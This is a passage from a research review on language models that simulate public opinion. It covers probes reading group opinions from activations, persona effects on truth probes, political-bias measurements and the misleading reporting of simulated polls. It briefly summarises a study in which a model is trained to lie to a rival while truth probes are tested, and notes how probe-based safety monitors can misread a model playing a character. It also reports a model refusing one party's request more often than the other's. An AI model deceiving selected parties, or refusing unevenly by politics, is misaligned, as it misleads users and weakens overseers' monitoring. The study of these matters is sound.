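Only the result for race and ideology remains significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the map for those traits is one of the least accurate. Robbani concludes that readability, accurate arrangement and use are three separate properties. Even when a probe can read opinion distributions from the activations and the groups lie at the right distances from one another, the model's answers can depend very little on either.

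The race and ideology result is good evidence that the model can use a poor map. It is harder to establish that the model ignores an accurate one. The patching experiment had only 12 pairs of groups for each pair of traits, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The model could also store the same information in several layers, so replacing one layer would change little. For age and party, patching layer 18 along with layer 11 made hardly any difference, but nobody has tried this for education and income.

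One head in layer 11 had a good map for every pair of traits, but copying only that head never helped. For race and religion, it moved the answers away from the target group's real opinions on average, and it did worse than copying a randomly chosen head in all 12 pairs. An accurate map at a location is therefore a poor predictor of whether intervening there will work.

Jahanparast and colleagues found large effects when they steered group features, which may still be consistent with these results. They measured each effect as a share of the difference between the model's own answers for two groups. If those answers differ as little as Mistral-7B's do, the features can control nearly all of the difference and still barely change what the model predicts.

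Studies of whether models use other kinds of internal information also give mixed results. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, but deleting the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a concept and its broader category was readable in four models, but how much the directions influenced word predictions varied widely. But Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* that steering along directions from truth probes reliably changed what models did. Researchers therefore have to test use separately for each model and each kind of information.

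For opinions, the patching evidence comes only from Mistral-7B. Robbani replicated the maps in a second model family but not the interventions. All measurements of answers used letter probabilities, which can differ from what a model writes in free text.

More recent chat models often respond to identity far too strongly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Claude and two Llama models on American and international surveys and found that they exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in confidence in banks but up to 67% of the simulated variation. Asking for a single answer could explain part of the contrast with Mistral-7B, since a shift in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% can flip every simulated reply. But the exaggeration also appeared when the models gave probabilities for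 all the options.

A model can respond more strongly to identity without being more accurate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), personas matched the direction of real differences between demographic groups in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. When the real difference exceeded five points, they reversed it more often than they matched it. Models that behave this way clearly use the identity in the prompt. For any of them with open weights, Robbani's ranking test could show whether the model's activations represent the groups more accurately than its answers do.

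## Whether an internal measure means the same thing under every persona

Researchers who compare a model's activations under a Democratic and a Republican persona usually apply the same probe to both. The probe's weights θ stay fixed, so the reading θ·x changes only if the activations x change. Treating that change as a difference of opinion assumes that the direction θ represents the same thing, such as "true" or "liberal", under both personas.

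Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. A probe estimates support correctly under a Democratic persona but 20 points too high on every question under a Republican one. Its estimates for this policy are 70% and 60%, so the measured gap between the parties is 10 points instead of 30. The probe still ranks policies correctly by their popularity among Republicans, because the error is the same for every policy. If the probe's direction reversed under the Republican persona, so that higher readings meant lower support, the ranking would be wrong too.

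### Questions that groups understand differently

Survey researchers have long had the same problem with people, who can understand one question in different ways. American surveys often ask respondents to place themselves on a scale from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative". Yeung and Quek (2024), in *Self-reported political ideology*, surveyed 3,828 Americans and found that respondents were not much better than chance at matching beliefs to the two labels, and that some groups knew the labels better than others. Some respondents got a scale that described the two positions without naming them. The correlation between ideology and party was 0.58 with the standard scale and 0.26 with the unlabeled one, so the standard question partly measures attachment to a label.

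Stanford CDDRL's *‘Black Conservatism’ and Familiarity with Ideological Concepts* summarises related research by the political scientist Hakeem Jefferson. In 2016 the correlation between ideology and party was 0.73 among white Americans and 0.001 among Black Americans. Jefferson argues that many Black respondents are unfamiliar with the terms "liberal" and "conservative". His evidence is that those who know the terms overwhelmingly identify as liberal Democrats. Treating every answer on the ideology scale as accurate would therefore greatly overstate the number of Black conservatives.

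Psychometricians call the missing property *measurement invariance*. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) explains, for translated questionnaires, that the scores of two groups are not directly comparable without it.

### "Liberal" and "good" under political personas

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether a persona changes how concepts relate to one another inside a model. Each persona was a single sentence, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or the same for a conservative Republican. They used eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and did their main analysis on Llama 3.1 8B.

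Under each persona they built 33 *semantic axes*, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. For each one, they recorded the activations for ten pairs of opposite words, subtracted one from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences. Then they measured where 9,493 common words fell on each axis.

With no persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (a correlation of .75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (.79).

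The angles between the axes changed as well. The cosine similarity between "liberal" and "good" was .39 under the liberal persona and −.47 under the conservative one. This rules out a simple account of personas. If a persona just added the same vector p to every activation, p would cancel out of each difference,

(h₁ + p) − (h₂ + p) = h₁ − h₂

and the axes would stay as they were. The persona must therefore change how the model represents words relative to one another.

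Some of the changes went beyond party loyalty. "Collective" aligned with "strong" and "successful" under the liberal persona but hardly at all under the conservative one. Under the conservative persona, "hard" aligned with "good" instead.

To test whether these changes resemble real partisan language, Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate word2vec models on liberal and conservative text, using about 69 million words of news, podcasts and campaign emails for each side. Word2vec is an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. For all 528 pairs of axes, the researchers compared the liberal–conservative difference in the word2vec models with the difference between personas. The correlation averaged .64 across the eight language models. This is a good match with what commentators and campaigns write, but Yeung and Quek's results suggest that many voters use the same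 words differently.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the changed geometry predicts behaviour. They pushed the activations along one axis, such as soft–hard, while the model judged words on another, such as good–bad. If two axes point in similar directions, pushing along one should move judgements on the other. The table gives the correlation between the alignment of the axes and the size of this side effect:

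| Axes taken from | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona | .59 | .74 |
| The helpful-assistant prompt | .54 | .64 |
| The opposite persona | .44 | .57 |

Each persona's own axes predicted its behaviour best, but the opposite persona's axes also did fairly well, so the two personas share much of their structure. The differences between personas were largest at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They were about half as large when Kozlowski and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens after the persona instruction.

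### Truth probes on contested claims

Kozlowski and colleagues rebuilt these axes for each persona. A probe normally stays fixed, so they also fitted probes for truth and morality without any persona and left them unchanged. They trained the truth probes on uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia articles, each paired with a slightly altered false version, and the morality probes on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions.

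Without a persona, the truth probes were 94–99% accurate on new uncontroversial items, and the morality probes were about 99% accurate. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that a truth probe built on sparse autoencoder features fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

Contested claims gave very different results. For claims that liberals typically endorse, the median probability of truth from an ordinary linear probe was 86% with no persona, 98% under the liberal persona, and well below 50% under the conservative one. For actions that conservatives typically accept, the median probability of acceptability was 3–21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and 67–97% under the conservative one. Across all eight models, only one statistically significant shift was opposite to the expected direction.

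Survey researchers can check invariance with questions that all groups should answer alike. These probes would pass this check but still give biased readings on the questions pollsters care about.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) offers a likely explanation. A probe fitted only where the truth and the expected answer coincide could be measuring either. In the experiment, a model learned to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with the ally had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked those conversations almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the secret number outright, so the result may not carry over to opinions that a model has to infer. Still, it shows that a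 reversed reading need not mean the information has disappeared.

Researchers simulating opinion may want a reading that changes with the persona. Under a conservative persona, a truth probe might estimate what conservatives would call true. Kozlowski and colleagues didn't test how accurate such estimates are, because they used GPT-5-mini rather than a survey to determine which side would endorse each claim.

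The risk for group comparisons depends on whether the researcher fitted the probe on text with personas. Ball and colleagues fitted their party probes without voter personas, though their ice-cream test gives some evidence that the selected vectors still promote party names under a persona. Tam's partisan direction also comes from text without a persona. Jahanparast and colleagues fitted their probes on prompts for all 22 groups, so a shift in scale between groups would at least have counted as error during fitting. The same problem arises in safety monitoring when developers fit probes on ordinary conversations and rely on them while a model plays another character.

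### Preferences under opposed personas

The best evidence that a direction can keep its function across personas comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeatedly had two models choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to score how strongly each model favoured each task, and fitted a linear probe to predict these scores. On new tasks, the probe's predictions for Gemma 3 27B correlated with the scores at .87.

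They then gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −.15 with those of the default Assistant, but the probe's readings under that persona correlated at +.24 with the persona's own preferences. A probe that had captured only the Assistant's preferences should have failed on the evil persona. In all 42 combinations of fitting a probe on one persona and applying it to another, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict.

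Steering gave clearer results. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Averaged over the six personas, the chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 5% to 95% when they reversed the steering. Steering could even make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the direction doesn't simply represent obeying the persona prompt.

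The readings transferred less well than the steering did. A correlation of .24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. When Gilg and colleagues fitted probes on one of the six personas and applied them to another, the predictions had a correlation of .67 with the first persona's preferences and only .43 with the second's. A similar bias in an opinion probe fitted on Democrats would make Republicans look too much like Democrats. Fitting on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation from .49 to .71.

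On a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, steering had no comparable effect. When the researchers fine-tuned that model into a sadist instead of prompting it to act as one, probes barely transferred in either direction. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the current version claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the results better.

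### Directions that change during a conversation

A persona can also develop without any instruction to adopt one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B. Their fitting data included a conversation in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model deliberately gives wrong answers, so that the probe would have to track which answers were factual rather than which were expected.

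They then replayed conversations in which the model claimed to be conscious or described the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, the probe rated false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, while its readings for general knowledge stayed about the same. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science fiction stories had much less effect. So fitting the probe on one kind of role-play had not made it reliable in another. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, also found that truth probes often responded to context that should not affect a statement's truth.

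The readings mostly moved with the model's behaviour. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0% over the conversation. The steering results are harder to reconcile with a direction that keeps the same meaning. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction normally made the model answer "yes" more often, but after the chakras conversation it made the model answer "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, steering still had its usual effect.

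A truth probe's scores change little when a model plays another persona. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible aether. The model played the characters convincingly, but the probe still scored false claims the character would have believed close to other falsehoods. Those claims scored only somewhat higher than ones the character would have rejected.

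Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of each statement, and Kozlowski and colleagues read them just before the model's answer, where persona effects are largest. The two studies also test different kinds of claims. Plenty of current text presents each side of a partisan dispute as true, but hardly any still presents the aether as real. A model may also use different truth directions for different subjects. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the hypothesis that these directions range from general to domain-specific.

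### One meaning with different readings

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if some directions work like the word "here", which has one meaning but refers to a different place for each speaker. The direction found by Gilg and colleagues could represent "what the current character favours", and a truth probe might measure "what the current character would call true". Each measure would then keep its meaning while its value for the same sentence changed with the persona.

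Gilg and colleagues' data support this account. Their preference probe normally scores true statements above false ones, but on Gemma a compulsive-liar persona reversed the order. On Qwen, Democratic and Republican prompts reversed the probe's readings of political statements. On Gemma, the gap between its scores for the two sides' statements nearly vanished under the Republican prompt. So the study with the best evidence for a stable direction also found flips like those of Kozlowski and colleagues. This account doesn't explain the reversed steering after the chakras conversation or the failed transfer to the fine-tuned sadist, where the direction itself may have changed function.

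An experiment could separate the two possibilities by using prompts in which the truth, the persona's opinion and the expected answer differ. For example, a liberal persona could answer some questions for itself and predict a conservative's answers to others. The researcher would fit one probe without personas and another on several groups, then, without refitting either, compare their readings with survey results for groups left out of the fitting. If a probe's scale means the same thing for every group, one line should relate its readings to the survey results in all of them. A line that is only higher or lower for some groups would point to a constant error, which a pollster could correct with a few real answers. If the line slopes the other way for some groups, that would mean the direction had reversed for them. Steering along the same direction under each persona would show whether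 its effect on the answers had also reversed.

Fitting a new probe for each persona would not answer the question, because the probes could differ. Jayabahu tried 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals on an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B. On conversations with the rival, a single fixed probe had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000 across all the wordings, while probes refitted for each wording had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' results alone would make it look as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

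## What the gap does to measurements of political bias

Unlike a simulated answer, a model's default answer has no correct value to check it against. If a probe indicates a left lean but the default answer is neutral, nobody can compute an internal-output gap from the disagreement, and neither result is automatically the better measure of the model's lean.

Researchers have measured language models' political lean with forced-choice questionnaires, free-text answers, paired requests from opposing sides, simulated votes on bills, and measurements of internal representations. The same model can look partisan on one of these measures and balanced on another.

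### Default answers to questionnaires

A forced-choice questionnaire records which option a model picks when it must choose. In the first large study of this kind, Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 Pew questions without a persona. They found that on most topics the models agreed with the American public only about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback had moved toward the answers of liberal, educated and wealthy people, though even these models gave conservative answers on religion.

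Their alignment scores, where 1 is a perfect match, show that the models changed in more than their political lean. The base model ada scored 0.811 with very conservative Americans and 0.791 with very liberal ones. The tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 with the conservatives and 0.711 with the liberals, so it was closer to liberals than to conservatives but further from both than ada was. It put nearly all its probability on one option, for example giving Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%, and real groups are rarely so united. This overconfidence probably explains much of the fall in both scores.

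Those models are long obsolete. Many later studies use the Political Compass Test, 62 statements that place a respondent on an economic axis and a social one. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) gave the test to seven open-weight models prompted with 200,000 invented personas. The answers covered 14–35% of the compass in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and up to 49% in those above 70 billion. A model's default answer is one point in that area, and the size of the area measures the model's flexibility rather than its political lean.

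### Models as voters, legislators and judges

Placing models and people on one scale makes a political lean easier to interpret. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, 2025) did this with 43 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4. They told each model to act as a member of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions from 2007 onward. They used a method related to DW-NOMINATE to place 42 of the models on the same scale as 1,327 real legislators. The models also decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases and, as "a U.S. voter", answered 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study.

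The results depended on the comparison group. Among legislators, most models fell between the two parties on the main dimension, though they were liberal on a second dimension that political scientists associate with civil rights. Every model that Aldahoul and colleagues could place among Supreme Court justices was to the left of John Roberts. Among voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

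Some models' rankings also reversed between the two tests, which would not happen if each model had a single underlying lean. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models in the congressional test and among the most liberal in the voter survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE moved the opposite way.

The moderate result in Congress may partly reflect a tendency to approve whatever is proposed. Bills that reach a floor vote mostly suit the majority party, and control of the House changed several times in this period. A model that voted yes on everything would agree with Democrats in some years and Republicans in others, so the method would place it near the middle.

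Averages also conceal differences between issues. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Aldahoul and colleagues liken the models to moderate voters whose strong opinions offset one another, but their own figures fit this description badly. They coded each answer as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal), so the variance of a respondent's answers is

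1 − (average answer)²

The models' mean variance was 0.60, almost the same as strong partisans' (0.61), while the median voter's was 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means giving one side's answer about 82% of the time, and a variance of 0.79 means doing so about 73% of the time.

Most of the lean seems to come from instruction tuning. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B mostly scored near the political centre, and the tuned versions scored close to strong Democrats on both the 2022 and 2024 questions. The shift ranged from 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans +4. This doesn't fit well with the idea that tuning hides an existing lean behind a neutral manner, because tuning added a lean in these models. A base model's central score may only mean that it has no stable position, since its liberal and conservative answers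 were almost evenly mixed.

### When the format decides the answer

Questionnaire results also depend on how the researcher collects the answer. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 study led by Xinpeng Wang, which found that different methods can give conflicting results. The option letter with the highest first-token probability may not be the option the model then writes. Aldahoul and colleagues avoided the problem by using the written answer, a single word. The problem still affects studies of open-weight models that rely on token probabilities, including most comparisons between probes and answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that token probabilities and stated percentages often favoured different options, which suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

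The order of the options can matter even more. Ma and colleagues list several teams, including Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, that tested this by rearranging the options. In an extreme case, Aldahoul and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral Nemo answered "support" to every question when that option came first and "oppose" to every question when "oppose" came first. A researcher who used only one order would have mistaken this position bias for a political profile. Most current models no longer have the problem to this degree. Among the 43 models, only the tiny Llama 3.2 1B was clearly inconsistent when the order changed, and it was also one of the most "liberal" in the congressional test.

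Wording still has some effect. Aldahoul and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare answers to differently worded prompts. The average kappa was about 0.7 when they replaced "pretend you are a U.S. voter" with a near-synonym. For a model that supports half of the proposals, that means about 15% of its answers changed, though they call the positions essentially invariant.

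A more basic objection is that questionnaires force a model to take a stance it wouldn't take in free text. Vasilyev (2026) cites two studies in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models' positions change when they can respond freely, and Barmettler (2026) found that models' abstract positions don't predict how they vote in concrete referendums.

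This objection also applies to the newest models. In October 2026 a research studio called Convovo asked two of them whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI replied that a test through its developer interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

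A Princeton study of ChatGPT itself supports that reply. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users in five states put the same questions to their own accounts just before the election. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The two studies differ in wording as well as interface, so the ban on hedging may explain more of the difference in their results than the interface does.

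The 92% and 97% also don't measure how strongly the models lean, because a model that always outputs the more likely name can turn a tiny preference into a near-unanimous result. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for are also rare, making up about 0.01% of US conversations in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). They were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), and voters have little other information about those contests.

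Results differ again for longer texts. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports on a study led by the university in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers then compared the stances in these texts with those of the Swedish parties. Five models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok was the exception, mainly on migration, crime and gender. The political middle differs between Sweden and the United States, so the five models could still be to the left of American voters.

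The partisan pattern returns when models are asked for a number. For 30 days, Vasilyev had five configurations of Claude, Gemini and Mistral chatbots score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5. The averages were +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. All five configurations ranked the administrations in this order, so the pattern isn't a quirk of one company's model. The models could still share a bias, and Claude Opus 5 had helped choose the actions. But the pattern doesn't prove bias, because the prompt asked for the policies' actual effects and there is no agreed answer to check the scores against.

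### Developers' tests of even-handedness

AI companies mostly test whether a model treats users the same way regardless of their politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same kind of help for two opposing views, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

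Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The order of the top four means little, because when GPT-5 also graded some of the pairs, it disagreed with Claude on 8% of them. Claude, Grok and Llama also had their developers' standing instructions in the prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

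More recently, Anthropic reported a 99% even-handedness score for its Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the result. In its own test, two of the models were judged even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs, but 36 pairs are too few to tell 99% from 90%. The site also retested a pair of requests for an email to a neighbour with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which declined to write the Republican version 7 times out of 10 and the Democratic version once.

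OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking graded the responses from 0 to 1 for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating personal opinions, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect on bias.

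OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones must be higher. If political responses made up 5.75% of the total, the share of US Claude conversations that touched on politics or social issues in Anthropic's October count, then fewer than about 0.17% of political responses would show signs of bias.

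Results for Grok show how little these methods have in common. Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test. A later version chose Republicans almost every time in Convovo's test, and Chalmers found Grok the furthest from the Swedish centre. In the voter survey by Aldahoul and colleagues, Grok models were the most conservative on average but still on the Democratic side. The versions differ, but all these results could be true of a single model, because it could write equally good essays for both parties and still name a Republican whenever a prompt demands a choice.

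### Several political dimensions inside one model

Even if probing a model's activations avoids the dependence on format, researchers still have to define left and right to build the probe. Suppose a model's activations lean left on taxes and equally far right on policing. A single left–right probe could read zero, as it would for a model with no lean on either issue.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore used four dimensions: equality versus markets, global versus national interests, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. They had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines. They then used three methods to learn a direction for each dimension from the activations of eight small open-weight models. Linear probes worked best, with average accuracies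 between 92% and 96% on held-out statements.

They also tested the probes on statements from an online political quiz and a media-bias website. The separate probes stayed accurate, while a probe trained on a single left–right axis became less accurate. This is the best evidence for separating the dimensions, though the quiz had also supplied the definitions of left and right for the training data.

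The evidence that models themselves confuse left and right is weaker. In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for authority, a right-wing idea. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a confusion that later layers resolve. But their method finds whatever varies most between paired statements, and in early layers the activations for left and right statements almost overlap, so the direction it found there could reflect length or style. It also classified statements little better than chance in several of the models.

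### Whether a neutral answer can hide a lean

Hu and colleagues also argue that a model's stated opinion may differ from its "internal intention". They gave Mistral-7B the statement that taxes on the rich should rise to provide for the poor, and asked whether its social impact was positive or negative. They then used the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding to activations from earlier layers, to see which tokens would score highest at those layers.

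Without steering, the model leaned toward "positive". When the researchers steered the activations toward the political right, the middle layers favoured "negative", but the last two layers favoured "subject", probably the start of a reply that the question is subjective. Late layers can evidently replace a stance with a noncommittal answer. But because the researchers had introduced this stance themselves, the example doesn't show that the model conceals a view when nobody steers it.

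They found something similar in Llama 3 8B, which tends to answer "neutral" to political questions. Steering in the same direction as the statement made the model produce political words, while steering against it made "neutral" more likely. That "neutral" may result from the conflict between the statement and the steering rather than reflect a settled view. A better test would collect questions that a model answers neutrally without steering, then check whether a measurement of its activations on each question predicts which side it helps more in paired requests.

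Outputs already provide better evidence that a model can be neutral in one context and lean in another. In the Princeton study, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate. But when its memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The answers changed in what they emphasised, but their sources and tone stayed much the same. The result is preliminary and the effect is small. Because the lean depends on the user's party and earlier conversations, an audit with a fresh account would miss it.

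How much a model's lean affects users has to be measured separately. In an experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues found that models told to argue one side of an issue moved people's attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with unsteered conversations. They detected no persuasive effect when the models talked naturally.

### A neutral model with a partisan direction

Suppose a hypothetical model is asked whether the government should raise taxes on high incomes. With no persona, it lists arguments for and against and takes no side. It estimates support at 80% among Democrats and 40% among Republicans, and the survey figures are 78% and 42%. A linear probe tells left-wing from right-wing statements with 95% accuracy. On a scale where the average left-wing statement scores +1 and the average right-wing one scores −1, the prompt with no persona scores +0.6.

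| Finding | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral default answer | The model takes no side on this wording | It is balanced in other tasks |
| Accurate simulated answers | It has learned what each party's supporters think | It agrees with either party |
| Accurate probe | Its activations distinguish left-wing from right-wing text | It leans one way |
| Reading of +0.6 | Something about this prompt resembles left-wing text | It secretly favours the tax |

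A model that simulates both parties well must distinguish them somehow, so we should expect it to have a partisan direction. Counting the direction itself as hidden bias would mean calling every politically well-informed model biased.

The reading of +0.6 needs more work, because raising taxes on high incomes is a left-wing proposal and the wording alone could produce it. A researcher can ask the reverse question, whether the government should cut those taxes. Suppose the reading is now −0.4. If the wording contributes w in one case and −w in the other, and everything else contributes c, then

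w + c = 0.6 and −w + c = −0.4

so w is 0.5 and c is only 0.1. Even the 0.1 might be an artefact, since the zero point of a probe depends on the statements used to fit it. If recipes and weather reports also read +0.1, nothing is left to explain. A probe fitted without personas may also shift when the model plays a character, so its readings for the Assistant and for a simulated Republican may not be comparable.

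Now suppose the researcher requests 1,000 pairs of campaign letters, and the model refuses 2% of those for the left and 12% of those for the right. This difference is a political lean in the model's behaviour that the neutral default answer did not reveal. It would still be a lean if the probe had read zero.

The researcher can now use the internal reading to look for the cause. If removing the partisan direction cuts the difference in refusals from 10 points to 2, and removing random directions of the same size does not, the direction contributes to the lean. If the difference stays at 10 points, the cause may be training that taught the model to refuse certain phrases. It could also be partisan information that the removal missed, since Tam's model still produced slanted text after losing its partisan direction. If refusals and letter quality had been equal for both sides, including across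 other tasks and users, the researcher would have found knowledge of partisan politics but no bias.

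## Using and reporting simulated opinion without misleading people

Most people who come across simulated opinion see only a percentage in a news story, a campaign memo or a client report. They can't inspect the model or the prompts, so they depend on the publisher to explain where the figure came from.

More organisations are producing simulated opinion figures. According to 50+1, the survey software company Qualtrics announced in March 2026 that clients could combine synthetic and human panels on one platform. A month earlier, the company Simile had raised $100 million to build AI systems that predict human behaviour. Some vendors now sell "samples" with no human respondents, according to *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR).

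Political campaigns are a likely market for simulated opinion. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), a column for the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The model answers in minutes, without the time and expense of interviews. Pollsters have also experimented with simulated voters. In Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, about the 2024 British election, four in five AI personas switched to a candidate from a different party after reading local candidates' statements. Real voters may never read such a statement, and Ipsos recommended the personas mainly for early creative work.

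AI interviewers, unlike simulated respondents, collect answers from real people. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, describes Charlotte, a synthetic voice that the research company Prime Radiant uses to interview people by phone. Charlotte may still influence how they answer.

### The maternal health "poll"

Heartland Forward, an Arkansas nonprofit, commissioned the Aaru simulation in which 88% of Americans considered maternal mortality a serious problem. On 19 March 2026, it launched a campaign to halve US maternal mortality within five years. Its press release cited the 88% and announced that Americans were united on the issue (Heartland Forward, 2026). The release disclosed that Aaru had used a "simulation-based polling methodology" only in a note at the bottom, which still described Aaru as "surveying" adults, with extra-large samples in nine Southern states.

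The results document, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), gives many figures to a tenth of a percentage point. It reports that nearly 60% of respondents had experienced complications during pregnancy or childbirth, or were close to someone who had. The poll had no real respondents, so this figure could only be an estimate of what people would report. Heartland Forward nevertheless claimed that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, was not subject to bias.

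The same day, Axios published *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with the founder of Heartland Forward's maternal health centre. It presented "findings by Aaru" that a majority of people trusted their own doctors and nurses. The simulated figures were 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. If both were three points too high, neither would be a majority. Axios later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm. On 31 March a second Axios story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026), attributed the 88% figure to the nonprofit without mentioning a simulation.

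Weatherby and Recht (2026) opened their 6 April *New York Times* essay, *It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling*, with the first of these stories. They objected that nobody had held the opinions Axios reported, and warned that people were close to accepting "pure fictions" as scientific and political knowledge.

In July the same campaign commissioned a poll of 1,001 registered voters. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 77% said maternal health in America needed to improve, and 86% said so after hearing facts about maternal deaths. The Axios story doesn't include a result for the question behind the simulated 88%, so we can't use it to judge how accurate the simulation was. The poll and the simulation both showed broad support for reform. But unlike readers in March, readers of the July story could see the sample size, the interview dates and how the facts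 given to voters affected their answers.

### Policy based on views nobody expressed

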